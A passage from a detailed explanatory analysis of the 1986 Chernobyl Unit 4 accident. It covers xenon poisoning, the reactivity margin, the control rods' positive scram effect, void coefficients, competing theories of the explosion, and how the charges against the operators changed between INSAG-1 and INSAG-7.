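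However, the reactor had more rods in reserve then than it did later. Chernobyl Critical's *Part 4* gives an ORM of 16.5 at 00:39, based on rod positions that investigators recovered after the accident. Tregub and Dyatlov remembered hearing or seeing figures between 17 and 19.5 at around 01:00. The IAEA says the ORM was already below 15 by then. Each calculation took so long that the two men may have been remembering outdated values. By 01:22:30 the ORM was 6 to 8. An early shutdown would therefore probably have been less dangerous than the actual one, though nobody has shown that it would have been safe.

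### The last 23 minutes

Once the power was under automatic control again, at 200 MW(th), the mood in the room relaxed. Tregub, a former reactor operator, did not like the low power but felt that it was not his decision. "Two hundred means two hundred," he said later. The factory specialists measured the vibration of turbine 8 until 01:16. Meanwhile the staff started the seventh and eighth pumps, as the programme required, although that number was meant for a reactor producing at least three times as much heat.

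The extra flow reduced the steam in the core, so the operators had to withdraw more rods to hold the power. They also had trouble keeping enough water in the steam drums. According to the Abagyan group, they raised the feedwater flow to between 1200 and 1400 tonnes an hour at 01:06 and cut it to about 270 at 01:09. World Nuclear Association gives the time of the increase as about 01:19. While the flow was high, the cool feedwater suppressed steam, and the operators had to withdraw still more rods. After the cut, the water reaching the pumps warmed to between 280 and 284 °C, close to boiling.

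At 01:22:30, the computer stored the data from which engineers at the Smolensk plant later calculated the ORM. The operators could have asked for the figure and waited for it. The IAEA thinks they probably did not know it. The power, water levels and pressure had just become steady, as the test required.

The operators closed the steam valves at 01:23:04. Someone was supposed to press a button at the same moment to imitate an accident signal. According to Gennady Metlenko's account in Chernobyl Critical's *Part 6*, his colleague Lisyuk misunderstood the command and pressed it about six seconds late, which caused a brief dip in the electrical supply. Dyatlov wrote that they had also agreed to press AZ-5 at the start of the rundown, and that he noticed Akimov had not yet given the order. For about 30 seconds, the flow through the four slowing pumps declined and the instruments showed nothing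 that called for action. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed AZ-5, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

### Did the delay poison the reactor?

According to Chernobyl Critical, many accounts claim that xenon built up in the reactor during the wait at half power and created the conditions for the accident. The recorded ORM contradicts this, because it rose from 16.8 to 26 rods during the wait. The equations for xenon explain this rise.

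Let I and X be the amounts of iodine-135 and xenon-135 in the core, and F the rate of fission. Then:

dI/dt = g₁F − λ₁I

dX/dt = g₂F + λ₁I − λ₂X − σφX

The constants g₁ and g₂ are the shares of fissions that produce iodine and xenon directly. The decay constants λ₁ and λ₂ each equal 0.693 divided by the half-life. The World Nuclear Association gives half-lives of 6.7 hours for iodine and 9.2 hours for xenon, so λ₁ is 0.103 per hour and λ₂ is 0.075 per hour. The last term is the rate at which neutron capture removes xenon. It depends on φ, the density of the neutron flow, which is roughly proportional to power, and on σ, which measures how readily xenon captures a neutron.

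Two simplifications make the equations easy to solve. Nearly all the xenon comes from iodine, so g₂ can be set to zero. Suppose also that at full power, neutron capture removes xenon three times as fast as decay does, which is a reasonable round figure for a reactor like this. Now let p be the power as a fraction of full power, and let y and x be the amounts of iodine and xenon relative to their steady levels at full power:

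dy/dt = λ₁(p − y)

dx/dt = λ₂[4y − (1 + 3p)x]

At full power p, y and x are all 1, and nothing changes. If the power drops suddenly to one half, y and x are still 1 at first, but the bracket is now 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so xenon increases. As the iodine decays towards its new level of 0.5, production falls below removal and the xenon decreases again. With t in hours, the solution is:

x = 0.8 + 1.77e^(−0.103t) − 1.57e^(−0.188t)

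Xenon peaks at about 1.25 times its original level after five and a half hours and eventually settles at 0.8. The reduction to half power lasted from 01:06 to 03:47, so 02:30 is a reasonable starting time for the calculation.

| Time on 25 April | Calculated xenon (full power = 1) | Recorded ORM, rods |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reduction | 1.00 | 31 |
| 07:10 | 1.24 | 13.2, or about 18 with the missing rods |
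| 14:00 | 1.16 | |
| 15:20 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | 0.98 | 26 |

The calculated xenon peak comes at about 08:00, close to the time of the lowest recorded ORM. By the end of the wait, the xenon had returned to about its starting level. The calculation assumes that capture is three times as fast as decay. Assuming twice or four times as fast changes the peak to 1.17 or 1.31 but hardly changes its timing.

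The match with the ORM is not exact, because the ORM also depends on temperature, steam and the distribution of power. It is also unclear whether the 16.8 at 15:20 included the 12 automatic rods. If it did, the ORM had hardly changed since the morning. If both readings left them out, it had risen by 3.6 rods while the xenon fell, which fits the calculation better. The Abagyan group's more detailed simulation gives the same main result, with the ORM almost back to its initial value by 22:00.

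The xenon began to increase again when the power fell during the night. If the reactor stayed at half power until 00:28 and then dropped to almost nothing, iodine was by then at 0.55 and xenon at 0.96. Xenon would then grow at 0.075 × (4 × 0.55 − 0.96), or about 0.09 per hour. A drop straight from full power to near zero would give 0.075 × (4 − 1), or about 0.23 per hour. The long wait at half power had used up much of the iodine, so the collapse poisoned the reactor less than half as fast as it would have without the wait.

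By 01:23 the xenon in this example has risen by about 0.08. A case described by the Shteynberg commission allows a rough conversion to control rods. If a reactor with an ORM of 26 automatically reduces its power from full to between 200 and 300 MW(th), the ORM can fall below 15 in about an hour. The equations give a xenon rise of nearly 0.2 for that hour, so each rise of 0.1 lowers the ORM by five or six rods. The rise after 00:28 would then have lowered the ORM by four or five rods.

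The ORM fell by at least 16 rods between midnight and 01:22:30, so xenon was only part of the problem. The World Nuclear Association also lists the loss of steam and the cooling of the graphite, both of which reduced reactivity as the power fell. The extra pumps and feedwater suppressed still more steam. Treating the core as a single point misses one important effect of xenon. The Shteynberg commission thought that the changes in power between 00:28 and 00:33 had rearranged the xenon within the core and distorted the distribution of power in a way the staff could not control. It considered the collapse and recovery of power "largely to blame" for the consequences of the accident.

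The IAEA attributed the staff's inability to reach the prescribed power to both the running at half power and the later fall to very low power. It was right about the later fall, but including the half-power running is misleading if it suggests that a longer wait made matters worse. The move to half power forced operators to withdraw many control rods on the morning of 25 April, but they had reinserted most of them by 23:10.

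### What if the test had begun on time?

In the example, xenon is 1.16 at 14:00, compared with 0.96 at 00:28. If offsetting each 0.1 of xenon takes five or six rods, the day shift would have had 10 to 12 fewer rods in reserve than the night shift. The readings of 16.8 rods at 15:20 and 26 rods at 23:10 suggest a similar difference of about nine. Chernobyl Critical concludes that Kazachkov's shift would have struggled to finish the test before it had to withdraw most of the rods.

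If the day shift had brought the reactor smoothly down to 700 MW(th), it would probably have ended up near or below the 15-rod limit, but with more steam in the core and a less distorted power distribution than the night shift had. The Shteynberg commission thought that the accident might not have happened at 700 MW(th), but noted that nobody had done the studies to confirm this. But according to Chernobyl Critical, section 3.5 of the programme required the staff to cut the power to a very low level, just enough for the station's own needs, immediately before the rundown. If so, even a test that followed the programme would have put the reactor in a dangerous state, though more briefly.

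After Toptunov lost power during the change of regulator, the night shift got the reactor back to 200 MW(th) and had 6 to 8 rods left at the end. If the day shift had lost power in the same way, it would have started with about ten fewer rods and run out before getting back to 200 MW(th). The reactor would probably have stayed down until the xenon decayed. This is a rough estimate, and shutting down a reactor in that state carried its own risk. But it suggests that the delay contributed to the accident in the opposite way to the one usually claimed. The delay cleared the xenon, which gave the operators enough reactivity to continue a test that would otherwise have ended.

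### Who prepared the test and who ran it

The delay also meant that a different shift ran the test. Kazachkov's shift had been preparing all morning and, by his account, had almost finished. He had gone through the programme of preparations section by section and found only one departure from the operating instructions, the disconnection of the emergency cooling.

Tregub's evening shift took over at 16:00, after what he described as a difficult handover involving four separate test programmes. He then had several hours to study the rundown programme. He found it vague, thought an electrician had evidently written it, and came away with "a ton of questions". At about 20:00 he was told to make sure Dyatlov attended. He telephoned Dyatlov at home and said he had questions, but Dyatlov refused to discuss them by telephone and told him not to start without him. Dyatlov reached the control room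 at around midnight, as Tregub's shift was ending, after stopping at Unit 3 to reprimand someone.

The test therefore fell to Akimov's shift, which had the least time to prepare. Akimov had been in charge when the power reduction began the night before, but he didn't know the programme well and sat down to read it after taking over. Razim Davletbaev, from the turbine department, recalled that Dyatlov reproached Akimov for taking too long and chased him out of his chair. Akimov then went from operator to operator, explaining what each had to do, while the power was still coming down. Chernobyl Critical considers reducing power during a change of shift one of the worst decisions of the night.

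The new shift seems to have been overstretched even before the power collapsed. When a signal warned of reduced water flow, Toptunov should have sent someone to check it, but he either forgot or was too busy, so Tregub telephoned someone to do it. Tregub was there only because he had chosen to stay and watch the turbine, and he had persuaded Gazin to stay as well. The control room therefore kept some of the evening shift's knowledge by luck, but Tregub no longer had authority over the reactor.

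This gives some support to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' suggestion that the test might have passed without incident on the day shift. Better-prepared operators might have held the power at 760 MW(th), or changed regulators without losing it. But Kazachkov, who had worked at the plant since 1974, had run the unit that morning with an ORM close to the shutdown limit, or below it, without considering the number important. Nobody at the controls on the day shift would have known how a low ORM could affect the emergency shutdown either.

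## Why did the reactor explode as it was being shut down?

RBMK operators used the AZ-5 button to end ordinary shutdowns as well as in emergencies, and it should have reduced Unit 4's power from 200 MW(th) to almost zero. Someone pressed it at 01:23:40, and three seconds later signals indicated that power was too high and rising dangerously fast. Most investigators attribute the surge to two properties of the reactor. Its control rods could add reactivity at the bottom of the core during the first seconds of their descent, and the steam that followed could add much more. The strength of both effects depended on the core's state at 01:23.

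### The core just before the test

The reactor was at 6% of full power with almost all its control rods withdrawn. A new core contains about 240 extra absorbers, and only one of these was left. In most of the core, the main neutron absorbers apart from the fuel and its metal casing were xenon and cooling water, and only the water could disappear within seconds.

The power had two peaks, one near the top of the core and a smaller one near the bottom, with heavy xenon poisoning in between. The Shteynberg commission considered this pattern normal for a partly used core with its rods out. But it made the chain reactions in the two halves almost independent, so absorbers entering at the top would do little to restrain the reaction at the bottom.

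Eight pumps were pushing about 56,000 m³ of water an hour through the channels. The water entered the core about 3°C below boiling point, by the commission's figures, and only the upper part of the core contained any steam. The strong flow carried off the heat, but it also meant that nearly all the reactivity that boiling could add was still to come. With a margin of only 3°C, a little extra heat would start the boiling.

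Low power also made the amount of steam more sensitive to small changes. At the pressure in the channels, water is about 20 times as dense as steam, so a little steam by weight takes up a lot of room. Let x be the fraction of the water, by weight, that has boiled. If steam and water move at the same speed, steam fills this fraction of the channel:

20x / (20x + 1 − x)

Boiling the first 1% of the water fills 17% of the channel with steam, while going from 10% to 11% boiled raises the steam's share only from 69% to 71%. Unit 4 was at the start of this range, where a little more boiling adds much more steam volume than it does in a reactor near full power.

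### How much steam adds one β?

For an RBMK with well-used fuel, the IAEA gives a void coefficient of +2.0 to +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for each percentage point of steam by volume. With fresh fuel it was −1.3 × 10⁻⁴. To express this in units of β, one needs the value of β for that core. The paper *On the possible physical mechanism of Chernobyl catastrophe* gives 0.0045 for Unit 4 before the accident. That is lower than the 0.0065 of pure uranium-235, as one would expect in a core that had built up plutonium. The steam needed to add one β is then:

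- 0.0045 / 0.00025 = 18 percentage points with the higher coefficient
- 0.0045 / 0.00020 = 22.5 percentage points with the lower one

If nothing else changed, about 20 percentage points more steam throughout the core would have made the reactor prompt critical. By the formula above, a core that starts with no steam reaches about 20% steam when 1.1% to 1.4% of its water, by weight, has boiled.

Turning all the water to steam would add 100 points, which at the same rate is 4.4 to 5.6β. The IAEA's figure for a total loss of water is 4 to 5β, which is reasonably close given that the coefficient varies over that range.

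The design documents, however, gave a negative void coefficient for both a new core and a well-used one. The designers had calculated that as the water thinned out, reactivity would first rise by about 2β and then fall below its starting value, so a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. Dyatlov pointed out in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that even this curve did not guarantee safety, because the reactor would have to pass through the 2β peak to reach the safe end. He thought the designers had considered only the extremes.

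Measurements did not match the design figure either. At Leningrad's Unit 1 and Chernobyl's Units 1 and 2, the void coefficient started slightly negative and reached about +5β as the fuel burned and the extra absorbers were removed. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 had also put the effect of losing all the water at +5β. These results count against a claim in the paper that supplied the value of β, which disputes the official explanation of the accident. The paper argues that experiments confirm the design curve and that only the accident supports the higher curve.

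### Why the power coefficient had turned positive

The power coefficient of an RBMK is negative as long as hotter fuel removes more reactivity than extra steam adds. In Unit 4, used fuel, missing absorbers and withdrawn rods had increased the reactivity added by a given amount of steam, and at 200 MW(th) each extra megawatt produced a larger volume of steam than it would have at full power. The opposing effect of hot fuel had not grown to match, so a rise in power led to a further rise unless the control rods compensated.

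The IAEA emphasised the low operating reactivity margin as the reason for the change that night. Dyatlov objected that this blamed the operators for a property of the reactor. The IAEA's own annex gives him some support. In it, the Shteynberg commission reports that measurements above half power showed the power coefficient moving from −4 × 10⁻⁴ β per MW to +0.6 × 10⁻⁴ β per MW as the void coefficient rose to +5β. The void coefficient approached that value even with the permitted 26 to 30 rods in the core.

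Dyatlov also estimated how much the missing rods contributed to the problem. He cited an article in which N. Laletin found that a change of 25 rods in the ORM altered the void effect by 0.5% in reactivity. By that measure, going from the permitted 15 rods to 8 would have added 0.14%, about a twentieth of the existing void effect of 2.5% to 3.0%. Counting from 30 rods instead of 15 makes the increase about 0.44%, still much smaller than the existing effect.

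Laletin had also found that the void effect is about twice as large in a core where all the fuel is equally used as in one with the same average use but a mix of old and new fuel. Unit 4 was close to the worse of these cases, because three quarters of its fuel dated from the first loading and almost all the absorbers were gone. Dyatlov's argument on this point is convincing. The low ORM made the steam feedback worse, but the fuel cycle had already made it dangerous.

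Nobody knows what the power coefficient was at 200 MW(th), because the designers had neither measured nor calculated it below half power. The measured value of +0.6 × 10⁻⁴ β per MW is small. An extra 100 MW would add only 0.006β, which a regulator could easily cancel. The value must have been higher at low power. After the accident, engineers reduced the void effect of these reactors to +0.8β, and Dyatlov reported that even then the power coefficient at 200 MW(th) was only just below zero.

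### Rods that began by adding reactivity

The control rods that entered from above had a neutron absorber at the top, and most also had a length of graphite, called a displacer, attached below it by a telescopic link. When the absorber was withdrawn, the displacer occupied space that water would otherwise have filled. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so withdrawing a rod with a displacer had more effect on the reactor.

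The core was 7 m high, but the displacer was about 4.5 m long. When the rod was fully out, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. When the rod started down, its absorber entered the top of the core, while the displacer's graphite replaced the water at the bottom and raised reactivity there. This is called the positive scram effect ("scram" is the usual term for an emergency shutdown). Engineers had found it during tests in 1983.

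The rods moved at only 0.4 m a second because they fitted closely in channels full of water, which damped their movement. At that speed, a displacer took about three seconds to push out the water below it, and a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

A single rod could not have done much harm, but according to Dyatlov, AZ-5 sent 187 rods down together, and all but the 12 automatic rods had displacers. Most started from the top. A rod already 1.25 m into the core could not cause the effect, because its displacer had already reached the bottom.

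The lower part of Unit 4's core could sustain a chain reaction by itself, so the displacers could start a runaway reaction there by pushing 1.25 m of water out of many channels, even while power at the top was falling. If the core had behaved as a single unit, the absorbers entering the top might have outweighed the effect of the displacers.

Pressing AZ-5 did not move the 24 short rods that entered from below. Chernobyl Critical reports that the plant was due to change this during the maintenance for which Unit 4 was shutting down. Nikolai Karpan, who investigated the accident, calculated that the short rods would have prevented it if they had moved in with the others.

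### How the ORM affected the shutdown

Research after the accident examined what an AZ-5 signal would do to an RBMK at different values of the ORM. The Shteynberg commission gives these results:

| ORM, rods | Effect of AZ-5 on reactivity |
|---|---|
| About 30, as about 100 rods each lowered 1.4 m | Strong reduction |
| About 15 | Less than one β removed in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Positive for the first eight seconds |

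With 30 rods in that arrangement, the absorbers were already well inside the core and there was no water below their displacers, whereas with 7, nearly all the rods had to start from the top. The result for 15 rods is also worrying because the rules called for an immediate shutdown at that value, so the operators would have used the emergency system just as it was becoming weak.

These results depend on how the rods are arranged as well as how many there are. Unit 4 had 6 to 8 rods and a core divided into two halves, so the first eight seconds after AZ-5 was pressed were likely to be dangerous, and the reactor exploded soon after them.

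An earlier shutdown signal would probably not have helped. Closing the steam valves to the second turbine would normally have triggered AZ-5 automatically, but the staff had blocked that signal at 00:43 while preparing to disconnect turbine 8 for the vibration measurement. The IAEA believed in 1986 that the signal would have saved the reactor, but wrote in 1992 that it might well have destroyed the reactor at the moment the turbine stopped. According to Chernobyl Critical, many people still believe the blocked signal was decisive.

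### From AZ-5 to the lifted cover

All three computer models compared by the Abagyan group show reactivity falling slightly in the first second after the AZ-5 emergency shutdown signal, before the lower part of the core dominates the reaction. In the calculations the Shteynberg commission used, nearly all the power moves to a region around 2 m above the bottom of the core.

At 01:23:43 the emergency signals appeared, and the power had passed 530 MW(th). It had risen from 200 MW(th) in three seconds, which means it doubled about every two seconds. The extra heat was boiling water in a part of the core that had contained almost no steam, so the void effect added to that of the displacers.

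Some of the fuel could have become much hotter than the core's average power indicates. In the models, the most intense point in the core produced about six times the average power. If total power had reached 30 times its starting value, it would have been 6000 MW(th), or nearly twice full power, and fuel at that point would have been giving off about 11 times as much heat as average fuel does at full power.

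Japanese researchers had tested what happens to fuel when it heats up this suddenly. The fuel began to disintegrate when it held 220 calories per gram, ruptured at 285, and exploded into small pieces at 320. RBMK fuel differs from the fuel they used, but the commission thought this would change only the exact thresholds.

The commission had no calculations for what happened after the fuel broke up, and it reconstructed the rest from the design of the reactor and the surviving signals:

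1. Hot fragments of fuel touched the water directly. The water flashed into steam, and the pressure burst the channels around it.
2. Steam from the broken channels filled the space around the core. The outlets could cope with about two burst channels, and the commission thought that serious damage to three or four fuel assemblies was enough to destroy the reactor.
3. The pressure began to lift the 2000-tonne cover plate. This jammed the control rods about halfway down.
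4. As the channels lost pressure, water turned to steam throughout the core. This released the full void effect of 4 to 5β, far above the one β needed for prompt criticality.

The times fit reasonably well. A signal for high pressure in the reactor space appeared at 01:23:49, nine seconds after AZ-5, when the rods would have travelled 3.6 m, about half the height of the core. By then the pressure in the steam drums had reached 75 kg/cm² on the left side of the reactor and 88 kg/cm² on the right. The commission took this difference as evidence that the runaway had begun in one region and spread.

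The emergency cooling would not have started by itself even if the staff had left it connected. Its sensors were in the compartments around the large pipes, while the break was inside the core.

### How firm are the calculations?

Small changes in the starting conditions greatly alter the calculated outcome. The Shteynberg commission relied most on a study that varied the initial distribution of power within a range of 20%. After 6.5 seconds, the total power was either 31 or 64 times its starting value (6200 or 12,800 MW(th)). The fuel reached a destructive temperature in 5 assemblies in one case and 40 in the other. Either number would have been enough to destroy the reactor, if the commission was right that three or four broken assemblies could do so.

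The Abagyan group's three models differ on whether there would have been an accident. In them, power rises to 3.5, 9 and about 80 times its starting level. At 3.5 times, the reactor would have produced 700 MW(th), less than a quarter of full power. Even fuel at six times the core's average power would then have produced only about 1.3 times as much power as average fuel does when the reactor is at full power. The hottest fuel in a normally running RBMK produces about twice the average, so that model doesn't explain why the fuel would break.

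The explosion is hard to explain partly because the computer last stored the state of the core at 01:22:30, before the steam valves closed and more than a minute before AZ-5 was activated. The commission's preferred study started from that state, although the core could have changed in the meantime.

None of the group's models reproduced the emergency signals recorded three seconds after AZ-5. Dyatlov replied that the equipment recorded only whole seconds, so the real interval could have been almost four seconds, which he thought did not contradict the calculated curves. The same rounding could also mean that the interval was little more than two seconds, which would fit the models less well. But a second record, on teletype, puts the AZ-5 signal at 01:23:39, which supports his reading.

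It seems that the rods and the steam together could have destroyed the reactor without another fault, although the calculations do not show that they had to. Later changes to the reactor give this explanation some practical support, because the same three models predict a fast enough shutdown with the new rods and the smaller void effect.

### Did something happen before AZ-5?

On 5 May 1986 a Soviet government commission adopted the early explanation that the pumps had stopped moving water and the core had filled with steam. Four days earlier V. P. Volkov, a reactor safety specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, had written to its director blaming the control rods and the large void coefficient. The institute then compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, including sabotage, hydrogen explosions, burst pipes, a failed regulator and steam in the pumps. Only the effect of the control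 rods' displacers was consistent with the data.

Nevertheless, the report that Soviet experts took to Vienna that August did not mention this effect. It described a rise in steam and power as the pumps slowed, and suggested that this might have prompted the staff to press AZ-5. Some foreign analysts found that steam alone did not produce a fast enough surge, because the two peaks of power lay in regions where the fuel was less used and steam had less effect. They looked for another source of reactivity and concluded that it was the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

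The Shteynberg commission found no increase in power before AZ-5. The flow of water had fallen by only 10% to 15% during the rundown. Dyatlov estimated that this raised reactivity by about 24 × 10⁻⁵, or a twentieth of one β, which the automatic rods could offset. A signal from the regulating system also showed that its rods were not moving down to counter a growing surge. That signal stopped at 01:23:30, so it cannot rule out a change in the last ten seconds before AZ-5, but no emergency signal appeared until afterwards. Chernobyl Critical mentions that one instrument showed an increase of between 15 and 40 MW, some of it from before the test, while the faster detectors stayed at 200 MW.

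The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov wrote that the work was finished and they wanted to shut the reactor down. He remembered Toptunov and Akimov talking quietly before Akimov gave the order.

Chernobyl Critical collects the other testimony, and most of it agrees with him. Razim Davletbaev, from the turbine department, said that a humming noise began some time after the order. Gennady Metlenko, who was watching the turbine's speed, said that Akimov gave the order calmly at 2500 revolutions a minute, and that he himself heard a rolling thunder at 2100. These two figures can hardly both be exact, because the turbine would have taken 36 seconds to slow by the first 500 revolutions a minute and only about ten to slow by the next 400. Still, the turbine speeds are better evidence for the sequence of events than anyone's sense of how many seconds had passed.

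Only Grigory Lisyuk, an electrician, testified that the power surge came before AZ-5. He said the reactor operator announced a dangerously fast change in power and Akimov then sharply ordered "AZ-5!" Lisyuk was on the far side of the room and could not say who pressed the button or which button it was. The teletype recorded AZ-5 twice, so he may have seen the second press. Akimov wrote in a note to Karpan that the explosion came after AZ-5.

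### The search for a further cause

The Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology, which designed the reactor, agreed that the rods had pushed the power towards the bottom of the core, but calculated that the local surge was too small to damage the fuel. In 1990 it therefore proposed that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps, steam entering the core from below, a leak in the lower pipes or safety valves that opened briefly.

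The commission replied that the institute's calculations were too sensitive to their starting data to support this conclusion, and that in four years nobody had found evidence for any of the proposed causes. The institute also had a clear interest in finding a cause other than its own rods, though this does not make its calculation wrong. One of the Abagyan group's three models, which gave a rise of only 3.5 times, came from the same institute.

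Pump failure has lasted longest as an alternative explanation. Chernobyl Critical traces part of its appeal to a timing mistake. The steam valves closed at 01:23:04, but Lisyuk pressed the button that connected the rundown equipment more than six seconds late. The slowing turbine powered the pumps for 36.2 seconds. Counting from the valve closure gives 01:23:40, which makes the pumps seem to fail just as the operator pressed AZ-5. Counting from Lisyuk's button press gives about 01:23:47, several seconds after the emergency signals. The recorded times at which the pumps lost power agree with this later time, so the pumps seem to have stopped because of the surge.

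In 1992 the IAEA declined to choose a trigger for the explosion. It thought that steam formed as the coolant flow slowed had probably added some reactivity, and that the control rods were probably "a decisive contributory factor". It also said that a pump failure or a burst channel could have caused much the same accident. It thought it did not really matter which weakness had taken effect first, since the reactor should not have had any of them.

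Dyatlov found this far too generous to the designers. In Nuclear Engineering International he wrote that calling the rods a contributory factor implied that a runaway was already under way, although no commission had found one. He believed the rods had caused the accident. He also rejected the idea that one or two burst channels could have started it. He expected the escaping water and steam to surround the graphite and cool it, both of which he thought would lower reactivity.

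Dyatlov also disputed where the water began to boil. The IAEA wrote that boiling had begun at or near the bottom of the core. Dyatlov answered that at 200 MW(th) it began only at the very top, because the pressure at the bottom is higher than in the steam drums, which raises the boiling point. The commission's statement that there was steam only in the upper part of the core supports him. He gave the margin below boiling as about 1°C and the commission gave it as 3°C, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because he compared the water entering the core with the water in the drums.

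Dyatlov was probably right about the boiling, but this did not make the core safe. If its lower half contained no steam, boiling could still have its full effect there when the rods shifted the power downwards. His point does weaken the case for an instability that began before AZ-5.

### Was the first explosion nuclear?

Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, attribute the core's instability to its size and weak power feedback. They also give a role to xenon in the upper half of the core, whereas the IAEA placed the heaviest xenon poisoning in the middle.

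A more radical proposal concerns the two explosions that witnesses heard within about three seconds. The Chemical Engineer's *New theory could re-write Chernobyl history* gives the usual explanation, which is that steam caused the first and hydrogen, formed when steam reacts with hot zirconium, caused the second. Others think both were steam explosions.

De Geer, Persson and Rodhe (2017), in *A Nuclear Jet at Chernobyl Around 21:23:45 UTC on April 25, 1986*, suggested instead that the first explosion was a set of nuclear explosions in one or a few fuel channels. (The time in the title is 01:23:45 on 26 April at the plant.) These would have shot a jet of debris 2500 to 3000 m high before the steam explosion. They did not mean that the reactor had exploded like a nuclear bomb. In *Interesting new paper on Chernobyl*, on Physics Forums, jimgraber quoted a warning that such explosions differ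 greatly from a bomb in how much energy they release and how they work.

De Geer and colleagues' main evidence comes from Cherepovets, 370 km north of Moscow and well away from the main track of the fallout. On 29 April 1986, scientists from a Leningrad institute detected xenon there in a mixture typical of very recent fission. De Geer and colleagues modelled the winds and concluded that the xenon could have reached Cherepovets only if it had started much higher than most of the debris. They also cited damage from a downward jet in the south-eastern part of the reactor, seismic measurements from about 100 km to the west, and reports of a blue flash above the building.

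The ordinary contents of the fuel don't easily explain the fresh xenon, but any violent surge of fission would have produced some. The height of the jet distinguishes this theory from the others, but it depends on measurements from one place and a reconstruction of the weather three decades later. The theory also leaves the trigger open, because rods and steam could have set off either a nuclear explosion in a few channels or a steam explosion.

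The journal's publisher promoted the paper as a new theory of the accident's opening moments. The press mostly reported it as a hypothesis, and Cosmos' *New finding* (2017) noted that a steam explosion remained the accepted explanation. NucNet's *Paper Puts Forward New Hypothesis On Chernobyl Explosions* quotes De Geer and colleagues themselves as saying that there was "a plethora of hypotheses" about those moments, many of them contradictory.

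## Which rules did the operators break?

In August 1986 Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the staff of Unit 4 had caused the accident by breaking rules. They submitted a written account, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986). The report by Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues is the same account in a different English translation. The experts said the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules".

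The experts listed six violations and gave a motive for each. Four of the motives came from the test. The staff had disconnected the emergency cooling so that it would not start by mistake, and had run extra pumps because the test required them. They had blocked one shutdown signal so that they could repeat the test, and others so that they could continue it while the reactor was unsteady. The other two violations were the fall in power at 00:28 and the withdrawal of too many control rods to overcome the xenon. Most of the six followed from a single plan. If each had arisen independently, the combination would have been very improbable.

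The Shteynberg commission had another reason to doubt that a whole shift had behaved so unusually. Psychologists from the Soviet nuclear ministry had compared the Chernobyl staff with those of other plants and found them typical, "no better, but no worse".

### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

That September, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group accepted the Soviet explanation in its report, INSAG-1. Its members found the explanation plausible and did not try to work out alternatives, although they warned that it would be surprising if every detail of their report proved correct. They had no evidence for judging the plant's rules. Dyatlov later complained in Nuclear Engineering International that the group had accused people of violating documents its members had never seen, and the group's 1992 account largely supports him.

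The group also didn't know about the positive scram effect of the control rods, though at least two of the Soviet report's writers did. At the end of May 1986, Abagyan and V. S. Konviz were among eight power ministry experts who sent investigators an addendum blaming the accident partly on the "fundamentally faulty" design of the rods. The August report's account of the accident left this out.

Its list of remedies, however, contained a strong hint. Engineers were to reset the rods' upper stops so that every rod stayed at least 1.2 m inside the core. The USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy explained that this would keep the chain reaction in the lower core from continuing to increase as the rods moved down. The advisory group seems to have missed the hint, since it wrote in 1992 that INSAG-1 would have been different if the group had known about these features of the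 rods.

The 1992 revision, INSAG-7, relied mainly on reports by the Shteynberg commission and the Abagyan group. The commission had compared the charges with the plant's Operating Procedures, the test programme and the computer records. On this evidence, the IAEA withdrew several charges and gave more weight to the reactor's design. It did not retract INSAG-1 as a whole and still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged".

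### The charges and what became of them

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW(th), which the rules forbade | No such ban existed | Large, because low power strengthened the steam feedback |
| ORM below the permitted minimum | Violation confirmed, on two occasions | None on the morning of 25 April, but large on the night of the test |
| Emergency cooling disconnected | The chief engineer could allow this and did, but the Shteynberg commission still counted a violation | None |
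| Two-turbine shutdown signal blocked | Allowed, and required at such low power | Probably none, since the signal might only have brought the explosion forward |
| Water-level protection switched off | Still working, but at the wrong setting for low power | None, according to the commission |
| Eight main pumps running | No rule forbade it, and the test programme required it | Disputed: the flow left little steam in the core, but the commission thought it may have hindered the runaway |
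| Too much flow through some pumps | Violation confirmed: up to 7500 m³ an hour, against a limit of 6500 to 7000 | None, since the pumps kept working |

The supposed ban on running below 700 MW(th) was not on the written Soviet list of violations. Soviet experts mentioned it orally in the week after the Vienna meeting, and the advisory group repeated it in INSAG-1 as a standing safety rule. The Soviet authorities introduced a minimum power level of this kind only after the accident.

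The IAEA and the Shteynberg commission disagree, within the same volume, about whether disconnecting the emergency cooling system broke the rules. The commission accepted that one document let the chief engineer switch off the system's automatic start, which in practice meant switching off the whole system. But it counted the disconnection as a breach of section 2.10.5 of the Operating Procedures, which required the system to be ready once the cooling circuit passed 100 °C while warming up after maintenance. The IAEA's more lenient reading seems fairer, because Unit 4 was shutting down for maintenance.

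The rules allowed staff to block the two-turbine signal when the load on the generator was below 100 MW of electricity. At 200 MW(th), the reactor could supply only about 60 MW of electricity. At 700 MW(th), it could have supplied about 220 MW, and the rules would not have allowed staff to block the signal unless they had first reduced the generator's load. Going to lower power therefore let them remove a protection without breaking a rule.

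Dyatlov gave a different motive for this than the Soviet list did. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that steam pressure was falling and the shift chief wanted to be able to cut off steam to the turbine without shutting down the reactor.

The water-level setting may have mattered more than the commission thought. At low power, AZ-5 was supposed to trigger if the water level in the steam drums fell to −600 mm. The operators had to select this setting by hand as they reduced power, but they left it at −1100 mm. As the power collapsed, the water fell below −600 mm and the reactor kept running. The commission's chronology records the first emergency fluctuation in the water level at 00:34.

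With the correct setting, the reactor would probably have shut down automatically at about that time. That shutdown would have carried its own risk, but probably less than the one at 01:23:40, because more rods were in reserve. The oversight may therefore have removed the last chance for an automatic shutdown to end the test.

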